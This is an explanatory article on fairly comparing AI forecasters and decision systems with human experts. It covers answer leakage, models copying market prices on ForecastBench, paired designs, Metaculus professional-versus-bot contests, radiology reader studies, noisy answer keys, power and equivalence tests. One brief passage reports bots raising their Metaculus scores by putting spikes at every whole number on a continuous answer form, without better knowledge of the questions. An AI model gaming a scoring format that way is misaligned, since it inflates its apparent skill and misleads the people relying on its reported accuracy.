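The most obvious way for an AI to copy an expert's judgement is from the prompt. A loan file may contain an officer's recommendation, for example, and a referral letter may contain another doctor's diagnosis. An AI with a search tool can also look up what experts have published, and a model may have learned their answers in training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) mentions a question on the prediction site Manifold about whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their bets since May 2023, so a later model could have learned the crowd's forecast along with the question.

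In tests on past events, the outcome itself can also leak to the model. Researchers ask the model to "forecast" events that happened after its training data ended, and limit its searches to older pages, but search engines often get dates wrong. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and asked only for pages from January to September 2024, one result highlighted its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Correctly dated pages can also give hints. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, probably because today's search engines rank old pages using what became important later.

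A model's stated training cutoff is only a rough guide to when its training data ends. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for one version of GPT-4o. When the prompt gave the cutoff as November, the model correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a visit.

Sometimes a question's inclusion in a dataset reveals its answer. Suppose a researcher in 2025 collects old questions whose answers are now known, including one from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the only answer that could be known by 2025 was no. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be deduced in this way.

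Leaks like these, together with uneven treatment of the two sides, make many early claims of parity doubtful. *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say* discusses a system that had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. The system was ahead only after a statistical adjustment that nobody applied to the crowd's forecasts. Without it, the system scored 0.0999. Some of the articles it retrieved may also have contained later information.

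An evaluator who has to use past cases should choose events from after the model's release, and only questions that could have been confirmed by now whichever answer was right. Forecasts of events that haven't happened yet are safer because the outcomes can't leak, but an AI can still copy other people's forecasts.

### How ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how hard it is to rule out copying. Every two weeks, the institute gives AI systems 500 new questions. A program generates half of them, called dataset questions, from sources such as share prices and conflict statistics. An example is whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual in the 30 days before a date three months away. The other half, called market questions, come from forecasting platforms and cover events such as fighting between India and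 Pakistan.

According to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, models on the main leaderboard receive the market's current forecast with each market question. That forecast is usually about ten days old by the submission deadline. A separate leaderboard tests models without the market forecast or any tools. The superforecasters also had the market forecast, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

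Those superforecasters took part only once, in July 2024. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compared them with the models of the time on 200 questions, and the superforecasters clearly beat the best model (p < 0.001). Today's systems have answered none of the same questions, so ForecastBench has to adjust for difficulty. For a market question, it takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Dominus calculates that the superforecasters averaged 0.0830 on the 57 market questions with known answers, against 0.1003 for the market. Their adjusted score is therefore −0.0173, where zero means as accurate as the market and lower is better. For dataset questions, ForecastBench estimates difficulty from how well other forecasters did.

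The leaderboard then adds the market's average Brier score over all market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, and converts the result to a scale that Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, call the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √(Brier score)) × 100

On the index, perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. The superforecasters' index is (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) × 100, or 75.6. The square root means the index is not a proper score, which the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged when a reader pointed it out. The conversion doesn't change anyone's rank, however.

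Index values from different dates are not comparable. In April 2026 the superforecasters led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. By August their index had fallen 4.7 points, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. The market had done worse on newer questions, which raised the average that goes into everyone's index.

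### The parity claim and the objections

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It tested whether each system was less accurate than the superforecasters, and the one-sided p-values were 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, 0.15 and 0.16 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Chance could easily produce these gaps, though that does not prove that the AI systems and the superforecasters are equally good. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

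The institute cautioned that its human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the statistical extrapolation connecting them to current systems becomes less reliable with time. It also noted that the ranking could change as more answers became known. Many confidence intervals overlapped substantially, so the institute considered the results better evidence of parity than of an AI lead.

A week later, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in the study worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. The objection is fair and limits the claim, although the leaderboard uses the median of the group's forecasts, which already removes many individual errors. The company also points out that sports statistics would settle some market questions, such as whether Messi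 would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo.

Its most important objection is that nobody had examined how much the leading systems relied on the market price. An older model, GPT-4.5, did seem to copy it. Bastani and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was shown. That correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, because two good forecasters will often agree, and about half of the market questions have prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%. But GPT-4.5 also submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions, which is hard to explain without copying.

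Cassi's system openly uses the market price. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the system searches for information and combines forecasts from several models. If the result is far from the market price, a language model reviews it and may change it. This last step improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01. It is a sensible way to forecast, but it means part of Cassi's record comes from the people who set the price.

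Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market while relying heavily on market-based trackers. The company says its own forecasters did better. Its example is that they put the chance of a rate cut in September 2025 at 100% when the market was in the low 90s, but one such success is very weak evidence.

Contests that hide the experts' forecasts provide better evidence. In spring 2026, Metaculus hid its professional forecasters' predictions so that bots could not copy them. The best bots finished 1.25 points per question behind the professionals, compared with 20 points a year earlier, according to Wilson. The gap shrank again in the summer. AI systems have almost caught up with these professionals without seeing their forecasts, although some bots may have used prices from public markets.

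The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but searches in early December found no results from it. In November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* described specialised AI systems as at least as good as the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. A new round would update the human forecasts, but someone would still have to score the price itself to learn what either side adds to it.

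### Scoring the copied answer

In August 2026, Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price in the prompt. Across 3,175 market questions, that price had a Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the price on the day forecasts were due. Copying the older price therefore gives an adjusted score of 0.0076 and an index of (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) × 100, or 70.93.

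| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Cassi's system scored 26.6 points more than someone who always answers 50%, but copying the price would have gained 20.9 of those points. The remaining 5.7 points are its incremental skill, compared with 4.7 for the superforecasters. An entrant with a search tool could have copied a newer price and scored 72.3, so that is a stricter baseline for such systems. Both Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat it too.

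Of 527 forecasters, 442 were significantly worse than the market after correcting for multiple tests, and none was significantly better. These tests used the price on the due date, about ten days newer than the price in the prompt, so some of the 442 may have done no worse than the price they saw. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored 70.93 or lower.

Without the correction, the p-values were 0.004 for Cassi's system and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, because the institute had singled it out for topping the leaderboard, which used largely the same results as the analysis, and good luck may have helped it reach the top.

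An evaluator can use the same method for decisions that are either right or wrong. Suppose an AI is given the experts' answers to 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the experts got 640 right. The AI repeats their answer in 900 cases and changes it in the other 100, correcting 70 wrong answers and spoiling 30 right ones. Its success rate is therefore 68%, compared with 64% if it had copied every answer. All the evidence of its own skill comes from the 100 cases it changed, which amount to fewer than 100 independent cases if they are clustered.

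Subtracting the baseline from everyone's score doesn't reveal who is copying, because if all entrants answer the same questions, it lowers every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) gives an example from July 2024, when ForecastBench tested 130 combinations of model and prompt. The winner was GPT-4o with the market price in its prompt, which had a Brier score of 0.100. The price itself scored 0.069, better than all 130. Listing the price as an entrant on the leaderboard would have shown this.

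### What each forecast adds to the other

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still have useful information that the market lacks. To measure this, the evaluator can fit a logistic regression, which predicts the outcome from both forecasts:

log odds of the event = a + b × (log odds from the expert) + c × (log odds from the AI)

The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If the coefficient on either forecast (b for the expert's, c for the AI's) is zero, that forecast adds nothing to the other. But when one side has mostly copied the other, the forecasts are so similar that the regression can't reliably separate their contributions. A more stable method is to fit the equation with and without the AI's forecast, compare the average logarithmic scores, and then do the same for the expert's forecast.

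Even a worthless forecast appears to help a little, because the regression fits some of the noise. With N independent cases, the average false gain is about 1/(2N), which is 0.018 for 28 cases and 0.002 for 250. The evaluator should subtract this from the measured gain, especially when the experts have answered far fewer questions than the AI.

Vaticinus Research, whose staff build forecasting systems, applied this method to 25 rounds of ForecastBench between July 2024 and May 2026, using the market price in place of the expert. After the correction, adding a standard language model's forecast to the price improved the average logarithmic score by only about 0.001, and newer models did no better than older ones. In the one round with human forecasts, adding an individual superforecaster's forecast improved it by about 0.09. A superforecaster's forecast therefore raised the probability given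 to the actual outcome by about 9% on average, compared with 0.1% for a model's.

The human figure is uncertain because it comes from a single round. When Vaticinus Research compared both groups on the same 56 questions, the difference was 0.087, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177. The analysis also appears to use the older price, from about ten days before the forecasts were due. If so, part of what the superforecasters added may have been recent news, which most of the models could not look up.

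The result for standard models may not apply to specialised systems that search for information. Outside teams' systems added 0.004 on average, but nearly all of this came from one round. Cassi's lead over even the newer price suggests that the best of them do add something.

### Running the AI with and without the answer

Regression can only estimate what an AI would have done alone, but you can usually find out by running the AI twice on the same cases, once with the experts' answer and once without. ForecastBench does this with its own models. Dominus compared 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts from 30 runs, and including the market price improved the Brier Index in 29 of the runs, by a median of 15.7 points. Without the price, the models did barely better than always answering 50%. These models had no search tools, so their low scores are weak evidence of what a system with such tools would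 achieve alone.

The two methods answer different questions. In 46 matched pairs examined by Vaticinus Research, every family of models made forecasts that were closer to the price and more accurate when it saw the price. The information the models added beyond the price was close to zero whether or not they saw it, so they had few useful insights of their own to lose by copying.

An organisation can run this test on its own files, but it has to remove clues to the expert's conclusion as well as the conclusion itself. A prescription can reveal a diagnosis, and a note that a loan officer asked for extra security can reveal doubts about the borrower. The evaluator should also block searches that would find the answer. If the AI's success rate falls from 68% to 55% when it works from the cleaned files, its original record depended heavily on the experts. It might still be a good assistant to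 them, but the 68% would not show how well it would do in their place.

The test is harder with people because they remember cases. They can decide a case alone and then again with the AI's advice, but any improvement might come from having a second look. Another option is to wait long enough between the two attempts for them to forget the case.

### Why agreement can be weak confirmation

Suppose half of a company's shipments arrive late. An expert and an AI each predict whether a shipment will be late, and each is right 80% of the time, for late and punctual shipments alike. If the expert predicts a delay, the odds that the shipment will be late are 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the AI independently predicts a delay too, that multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

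Suppose that the AI copies the expert in three quarters of cases, chosen at random, and makes its own prediction in the rest. If a shipment will be late, the chance that both predict a delay is 0.8 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.76. If it will be on time, the chance is 0.2 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.16. The odds are 0.76/0.16, or 4.75 to 1.

| Share of cases in which the AI copies | How often the two agree | Chance of a delay when both predict one |
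|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 94% |
| Half | 84% | 86% |
| Three quarters | 92% | 83% |
| All | 100% | 80% |

As the AI copies more, it agrees with the expert more often, but each agreement provides less evidence. Disagreements are still informative, because the AI can't have copied in those cases. If the expert predicts a delay and the AI doesn't, the chance of a delay is 50%, however often the AI copies in other cases.

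Two deciders' judgements can also overlap without any copying, because both looked at the same evidence. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested how well professionals allow for this. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, and varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged the estimates against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

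The AI was an image classifier from 2019 that used only the X-ray, and it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own towards them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. Seeing the AI's estimates made them more accurate when those estimates were close to zero and less accurate when they were in the middle of the range.

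To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues used a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources:

log odds with the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds without the AI)

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of the factor by which its estimate should change the odds. A radiologist who combined everything correctly would have b = d = 1 and would count only what the AI added to their own reading. In the best-fitting version, the radiologists treated the AI's estimate as if it were independent of their own and also gave it too little weight, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.87. Estimating these weights required each radiologist's opinion of the same patient with and without the AI. One group gave the two opinions at least two weeks apart, and the other always gave the opinion without the AI first.

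Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and puts the probability at 50%, while the AI puts it at 30%. The AI has examined the same shadow and found it less worrying than the radiologist did, so the right answer may well be below 50%. But because 30% is well above 10%, someone who treated the AI's estimate as independent and gave it full weight would raise the probability. They would multiply the odds by (0.3/0.7)/(0.1/0.9), or about 3.9, and arrive at 79%. The weights that the researchers estimated give about 59%, which is still above 50%.

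The radiologists made this kind of mistake. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, although combining the information correctly would have lowered them. In about 22% of assessments, treating the two sources as independent would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction. The AI's advice increased the average error in those assessments by 0.043, compared with an average error of 0.22 across the experiment.

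Giving the AI's advice too little weight would not by itself have made the radiologists worse, because they would still have moved in the right direction. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the information better. Their calculation depends on the accuracy of a 2019 classifier, and a better AI would change which cases should go to each. Radiologists should record their own opinion before they see the AI's, because no later analysis can fully separate the two.

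## Testing AI and experts on the same cases

An organisation that can run a new test can use a paired comparison instead of correcting existing track records. The AI and the experts decide the same cases separately, and the evaluator analyses the difference between their results on each case. Unusually hard cases lower both success rates, whereas in separate records they might lower only one.

### What pairing does to the standard error

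Give each decision a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong, and subtract the expert's mark from the AI's in every case. The variance of this difference is

σ²(AI) + σ²(expert) − 2r × σ(AI) × σ(expert)

where r is the correlation between the two deciders' results across cases. Correlation between the cases in one record makes an average less precise. Correlation between two deciders on the same case makes their difference more precise, because whatever makes a case hard for both of them cancels out.

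Suppose the AI from the worked example and one expert decide the same 1,000 independent cases.

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 525 | 155 |
| AI wrong | 115 | 205 |

The AI is right 68% of the time and the expert 64%, and the correlation (r) between whether each is right on a given case is 0.4. If they had judged separate sets of 1,000 cases each, the standard error of the 4-point gap would be 2.12 points and z would be 1.89. Because they judged the same 1,000 cases, the standard error is 1.64 points and z is 2.44, which makes the gap statistically significant at the 5% level.

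The evaluator can calculate this without knowing r. For decisions marked right or wrong, the variance of the difference is the share of cases in which only one decider was right, minus the square of the gap in accuracy, or 0.27 − 0.04² = 0.268. The 730 cases in which both were right or both were wrong provide no evidence about which is better. In the other 270, the AI was the one that was right 155 times, compared with about 135 expected if the two were equally accurate. If the deciders state probabilities, the evaluator subtracts one's Brier or logarithmic score from the other's in each case, then divides the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of cases to get the standard error.

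Clustering can still affect the result, but only if the differences between the AI's and the expert's scores are correlated within clusters. A bad month that hurts both equally cancels out, while a new kind of fraud that the AI misses and the expert catches shifts many differences in the same direction. If the 1,000 cases came in 100 weekly batches of ten, and the differences within a week had a correlation (ρ) of 0.02, the design effect would be 1.18 and z would fall from 2.44 to 2.25.

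### Keeping the conditions fair

Giving the expert and the AI identical files shows which makes better use of the same facts. Letting each work as it normally would, with the expert phoning an applicant, for example, and the AI searching thousands of pages, shows which would do the job better. Either test is reasonable, but the organiser has to choose between them before starting.

Metaculus chose the second approach for its contests between professional forecasters and AI bots. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, the professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots had only an hour and a half at the end of the three days, but could use news that a professional might have missed. Neither side could see the other's forecasts.

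Even the answer form can favour one side. Some Metaculus questions had whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, but used a form designed for continuous quantities. Bots could submit a forecast with a spike at every whole number, which raised their scores without any better knowledge of aircraft, whereas people had to draw their forecasts by clicking on a screen. Metaculus changed the format of such questions when it found them.

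The organiser also has to decide whether to compare the AI with one expert or with a panel. A panel's median or majority removes some individual errors, so it is the right standard if a committee makes the decisions now, but too high a standard if single experts do. Combining AI systems also removes some individual errors. In spring 2026 the best single bot finished 4.5 points a question behind the professionals' combined forecast, while combinations of two to ten bots were mostly about 2 points behind.

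To compare the AI with the best expert, the evaluator should choose that expert by their results on earlier cases and compare the two only on new cases, so that the expert's earlier luck doesn't affect the comparison. A company that would replace its whole panel with the AI should compare it with the average expert instead.

The evaluator also needs a rule for missing answers. Suppose the AI fails to answer 50 of 1,000 cases and gets 680 of the other 950 right. Its success rate is 71.6% if the evaluator leaves out the missing cases, and 68% if they count as wrong. If experts take the missing cases and get their usual 64% right, the combined rate is 71.2%. This combined rate is the most useful figure for an organisation that plans to send unanswered cases to experts.

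The way skipped questions are scored can change who wins. Metaculus ranked individual bots and professionals by total score on the spring questions, so a skipped question counted as zero, the score of an average entrant. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th. Its average of 23.2 points a question was higher than that of six of the ten professionals, so at most four professionals beat every bot by average score, compared with nine by total score. Ranking by total is still sensible, since a high average over fewer questions is more likely to be luck.

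Bots also had some protection from their worst mistakes. Metaculus's system rejected numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range, so a very bad forecast became a missing one. The form people used didn't let them make such forecasts.

### When the experts are a sample too

A test with one expert may show that the AI is better than that expert. To learn about experts in general, the evaluator needs several, and has to treat them as a sample just like the cases. If J experts each decide the same n cases, the variance of the average gap between the AI and the experts is

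σ²(expert)/J + σ²(case)/n + σ²(rest)/(Jn)

The first term reflects differences in skill between experts. The second reflects cases that suit the AI better or worse than they suit experts in general, and the third covers everything else, such as one expert's mistake on one case. Adding more cases reduces only the second and third terms.

In the worked example, the experts' skill has a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Suppose the standard deviations for cases and for the remaining variation are 36 points each, which roughly matches the table of 1,000 cases above.

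| Design | Expert decisions | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 expert, 1,000 cases | 1,000 | 7.0 points |
| 5 experts, all deciding the same 1,000 cases | 5,000 | 3.3 points |
| 25 experts, all deciding the same 1,000 cases | 25,000 | 1.8 points |
| 25 experts, each deciding a different 40 of the 1,000 cases | 1,000 | 2.1 points |
| 25 experts, all deciding the same 10,000 cases | 250,000 | 1.4 points |

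The fourth design is by far the most efficient. It needs no more expert decisions than the first, and the AI still decides every case that an expert does. Its standard error is about half that of the separate records, which is 4.0 points after allowing for clustering.

Radiology has used designs of this kind for decades, because hospitals want to know whether a new scanner or program helps radiologists in general. The usual measure of accuracy there is the chance that a reader gives a higher suspicion score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Nobody can calculate that for a single case, so the formula above doesn't apply directly. Obuchowski and Rockette (1995), in *Hypothesis Testing of Diagnostic Accuracy for Multiple Readers and Multiple Tests*, worked with each reader's overall accuracy instead. If J readers examine the same cases with each of two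 methods, the variance of the difference between the methods is

(2/J) × [σ²(reader × method) + σ²(error) − Cov₁ + (J − 1)(Cov₂ − Cov₃)]

The first term in the brackets measures how much the effect of the method varies between readers. The second measures how much one reader's accuracy score varies by chance with the particular cases. The three covariances arise because everyone reads the same cases. Cov₁ is the covariance between the errors of one reader using both methods, Cov₂ between those of two readers using the same method, and Cov₃ between those of two readers using different methods. Analysts can estimate them by leaving out one case at a time, recalculating the scores, and measuring how they vary together. As the number of readers grows, the variance approaches 2(Cov₂ − Cov₃), and only adding cases can reduce it further.

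An AI that works alone doesn't fit this design, because there are many radiologists but only one AI. The evaluator can still compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologists' average and allow for luck in which radiologists and cases were chosen. But testing one AI doesn't show how much AI systems vary, so the result applies only to the version and instructions tested, compared with similar radiologists on similar cases.

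### When the right answer is uncertain

Both kinds of test need an answer key, which in medicine often comes from a vote among other experts. Errors in the key make deciders look more alike. If a yes-or-no key is wrong in a random 10% of cases, a decider who is really right 68% of the time will score 0.9 × 68 + 0.1 × 32 = 64.4%, and one who is right 64% of the time will score 61.2%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.2, and detecting it takes about one and a half times as many cases.

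*The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same expert can look barely better than a coin toss on cases where experts often disagree, and far better on cases where they mostly agree. If each expert has a 60% chance of choosing the majority's answer, a new expert will score about 60% against that answer, and someone tossing a coin will score 50%. If that chance is 90%, the new expert will score about 90%, and the person tossing a coin will still score 50%.

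Five radiologists separately labelled 500 chest X-rays. The AI and three other radiologists judged the same X-rays. The table shows how often the AI and these three radiologists agreed with the majority of the five about whether an X-ray showed a support device, such as a pacemaker or a tube.

| Labelling radiologists who agreed | X-rays | Gemini 3 | The three other radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
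| 3 of 5 | 50 | 62% | 67% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 77% | 90% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 72% | 98% |
| All | 500 | 72% | 93% |

The gap is 5 points on cases with doubtful labels and 26 points on cases with unanimous labels. Gemini 3 is an older model, so the table is weak evidence about systems from late 2026. But the effect of doubtful labels would be the same for any model.

A more striking example in the paper is less reliable. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 nearly matched the radiologists overall on F1, a score that combines the share of real findings detected with the share of reported findings that were correct. On cases where the labels were unanimous, Gemini 3 scored 0.35 and the radiologists scored 0.70. But only about six patients in that group had an enlarged heart, so two or three patients could account for much of the difference.

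Elangovan and colleagues advise reporting results separately for each level of agreement when overall scores fall below about 80%, a rule-of-thumb threshold. Looking only at unanimous cases would be a mistake, because these may also be the easy ones, and an organisation may want help mainly with the hard ones. If a later event, such as a biopsy or a loan repayment, can settle a disputed case, it makes a better answer key than a vote.

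The experts being tested should never help write the answer key. The same paper reanalyses about 200,000 German breast scans, using one of the two doctors who had examined each scan as the human competitor. Where the two doctors agreed, their shared opinion was treated as the right answer, so the competitor automatically scored 100% on those scans. A key written by separate experts is fairer, but it can still favour people with the same training. If both groups learned the same mistaken rule, an AI that correctly departs from it will be marked wrong.

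### Ten professionals against ten bots

Forecasting contests avoid this problem because events determine the correct answers. The Metaculus contests are among the closest examples of a fair paired test. The professionals answer a random sample of the questions set for the bots. Metaculus chooses the professionals for their past forecasting, and it chooses the ten bots by their total scores on the questions the professionals don't answer. In spring 2026, there were 198 of those questions and 99 that both groups answered.

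Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts, leaving out anyone who missed the question. The bot team's score is then

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

If the bots give an event a 60% probability, the professionals give it 80%, and it happens, the bots score −28.8. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, for example 57% instead of 70%. An average of −1.25 means a probability about 1.2% lower.

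| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer interval is an estimate from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points.

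The bots seemed to get worse during the first four seasons, but the intervals are so wide that their true score could have been −15 throughout, as Metaculus pointed out at the time. Two changes could explain a real decline, if there was one. The 2025 contests added multiple-choice and numerical questions, on which the bots did worse, and the professionals had practised working as a team.

The later improvement, from −20.03 to −1.25, is much clearer. It is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck. The further rise to −0.26 could easily be chance (p = 0.784). The professionals have been ahead in all six seasons, but their lead in 2026 was too small to show that they were really better.

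In the spring, the professionals scored better than the bots on 64% of the questions. If the questions were independent, two equally good teams would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. But the average scores were nearly equal, because when the bots won, they often won by more. An organisation harmed by each bad miss should compare average scores, while one that only cares which forecast is closer should count wins. Either one should choose its measure before seeing the results, so that it can't pick whichever measure supports the side it already favours.

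The bots were also slightly ahead on numerical questions and behind on the other types. The contest had only nine multiple-choice questions, so comparisons by question type are too imprecise to guide a decision.

Near-parity applies to the best bots combined, not to AI forecasters in general. When Wilson combined all 274 bots from the summer, the team scored −12.08. In the spring, too, teams of 30 or more did clearly worse than teams of ten or fewer. A median can remove the unrelated errors of good forecasters, but it will be mediocre if most of the team is.

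Individually, the professionals still led. In the summer, four of the ten had higher total scores than every bot, down from nine in the spring. Their lead as a team was smaller, probably because combining forecasts helped the bots more than it helped them. But the professionals could read one another's forecasts, so their scores, like those of the superforecasters' teams, don't show how well one of them would do alone.

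### How an AI could win the Metaculus Cup

On 2 September 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result, a narrow win for the professionals. Three days later, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

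The two results don't conflict. Anyone can enter the Cup, so entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and they compete as individuals rather than as a team of ten. The scoring also differs, because entrants earn more points the longer they stay close to the right answer, which helps a bot that can check the news on every question every day. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests.

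Astral Codex Ten notes that luck also matters more in the Cup, which has only about fifty questions. In the spring contest between professionals and bots, a typical professional's average score over 99 questions had a margin of error of about 7 points. With 50 questions, it would have been about 10. The best and worst of the ten professionals' averages were less than 7 points apart, so the winner of a Cup among them would be decided mostly by luck.

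We can estimate how surprising the top five would be if AIs and people were equally good. Most people who enter a Cup answer too few questions to have a chance. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but also 33rd of the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions. If a Cup had 54 serious entrants, ten of them AIs, and all were equally skilled, one of the AIs would win 19% of the time, and AIs would take at least three of the top five places about 4% of the time.

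The September result is therefore moderate evidence that the AIs were better than the typical serious entrant, though the 4% would rise if more than ten AIs had competed. The evidence for Liang's bot is stronger because it was also leading Metaculus's contest for bots, which Metaculus says runs over the same months and has 300 to 500 questions a season. Neither result shows that the bot would beat a team of ten professionals.

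### How many cases a test needs

Before running a test, the organiser should work out how small a gap it could detect. The power of a test is its chance of finding a significant result when there is a real gap of a given size. To reach the usual target of 80%, the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. The first number is the threshold for significance, and the second is the extra needed to clear it four times out of five. The required number of independent cases is

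n = (2.8 × standard deviation of the differences / gap)²

The spring interval, −4.87 to 2.37, extends 3.62 points on either side of the average, so the standard error is about 1.82 points. Multiplying that by √99 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points for the differences between the teams.

| True gap between the teams | Questions needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 26 |
| 5 points | 103 |
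| 2.5 points | 414 |
| 1.25 points | about 1,650 |
| 0.26 points | about 38,000 |

A season of 99 questions can reliably detect a gap of about 5 points. If the true gap were the 1.25 points seen in spring, detecting it would take about 1,650 questions, or five and a half years at three seasons a year, and both teams would have changed long before then. This calculation assumes that the questions are independent. Metaculus gives every question in the professionals' contest full weight, so if some of them share a cause, the teams would need more than 1,650.

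The standard deviation can change between seasons. In April–June 2025 it was about 42 points, more than twice the spring figure, because the two teams' forecasts were further apart. Detecting a gap of 5 points would then have taken about 550 questions. An organiser should estimate the standard deviation from a small pilot and plan for more cases than that estimate requires.

In the worked example, a test on 1,000 shared cases would detect a true gap of 4 points only about 68% of the time. For 80% power, the organisation would need about 1,300 shared cases. If the AI and the experts decided different cases, it would need about 2,200 cases for each.

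### Showing that two deciders are about equal

A test that finds no significant gap has not shown that the deciders are equal, as Metaculus points out about its own spring result.

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a gap large enough to matter. The organiser first chooses a margin, the largest gap that wouldn't matter in practice. The evaluator then tests whether the AI is worse by more than the margin, and separately whether it is better by more than the margin. If the data reject both at the 5% level, the deciders are equivalent within that margin. A quicker way to get the same result is to check whether the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

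For the spring contest, the 90% interval runs from about −4.3 to 1.8 points, which shows that the bots and professionals were equal within 5 points, but not that they were equal within 3. The summer result was closer to zero, but its 90% interval runs from about −5.6 to 5.0, so it doesn't quite show equality even within 5 points. An equivalence test requires precision as well as a small gap, and the summer data are less precise.

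The margin has to depend on how the forecasts will be used. A five-point gap means the AI typically gives the actual outcome a probability 5% lower than the experts do, such as 66.5% instead of 70%. A company planning a factory might not care about this difference, but a trader making thousands of bets would. If the organiser chose the margin after seeing the interval, almost any result could pass.

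Often the organisation only needs to know that the AI is not much worse. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A buyer might accept a slightly less accurate forecast at that price. The evaluator then only needs to test whether the AI is worse by more than the margin the buyer would accept. The spring bots pass this test with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 4.

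When the Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity on ForecastBench, it also relied on a test that found no significant gap. To establish parity, someone would have to choose the largest gap that would still count as parity and run an equivalence test, preferably on questions that both the AI and the human forecasters answer.

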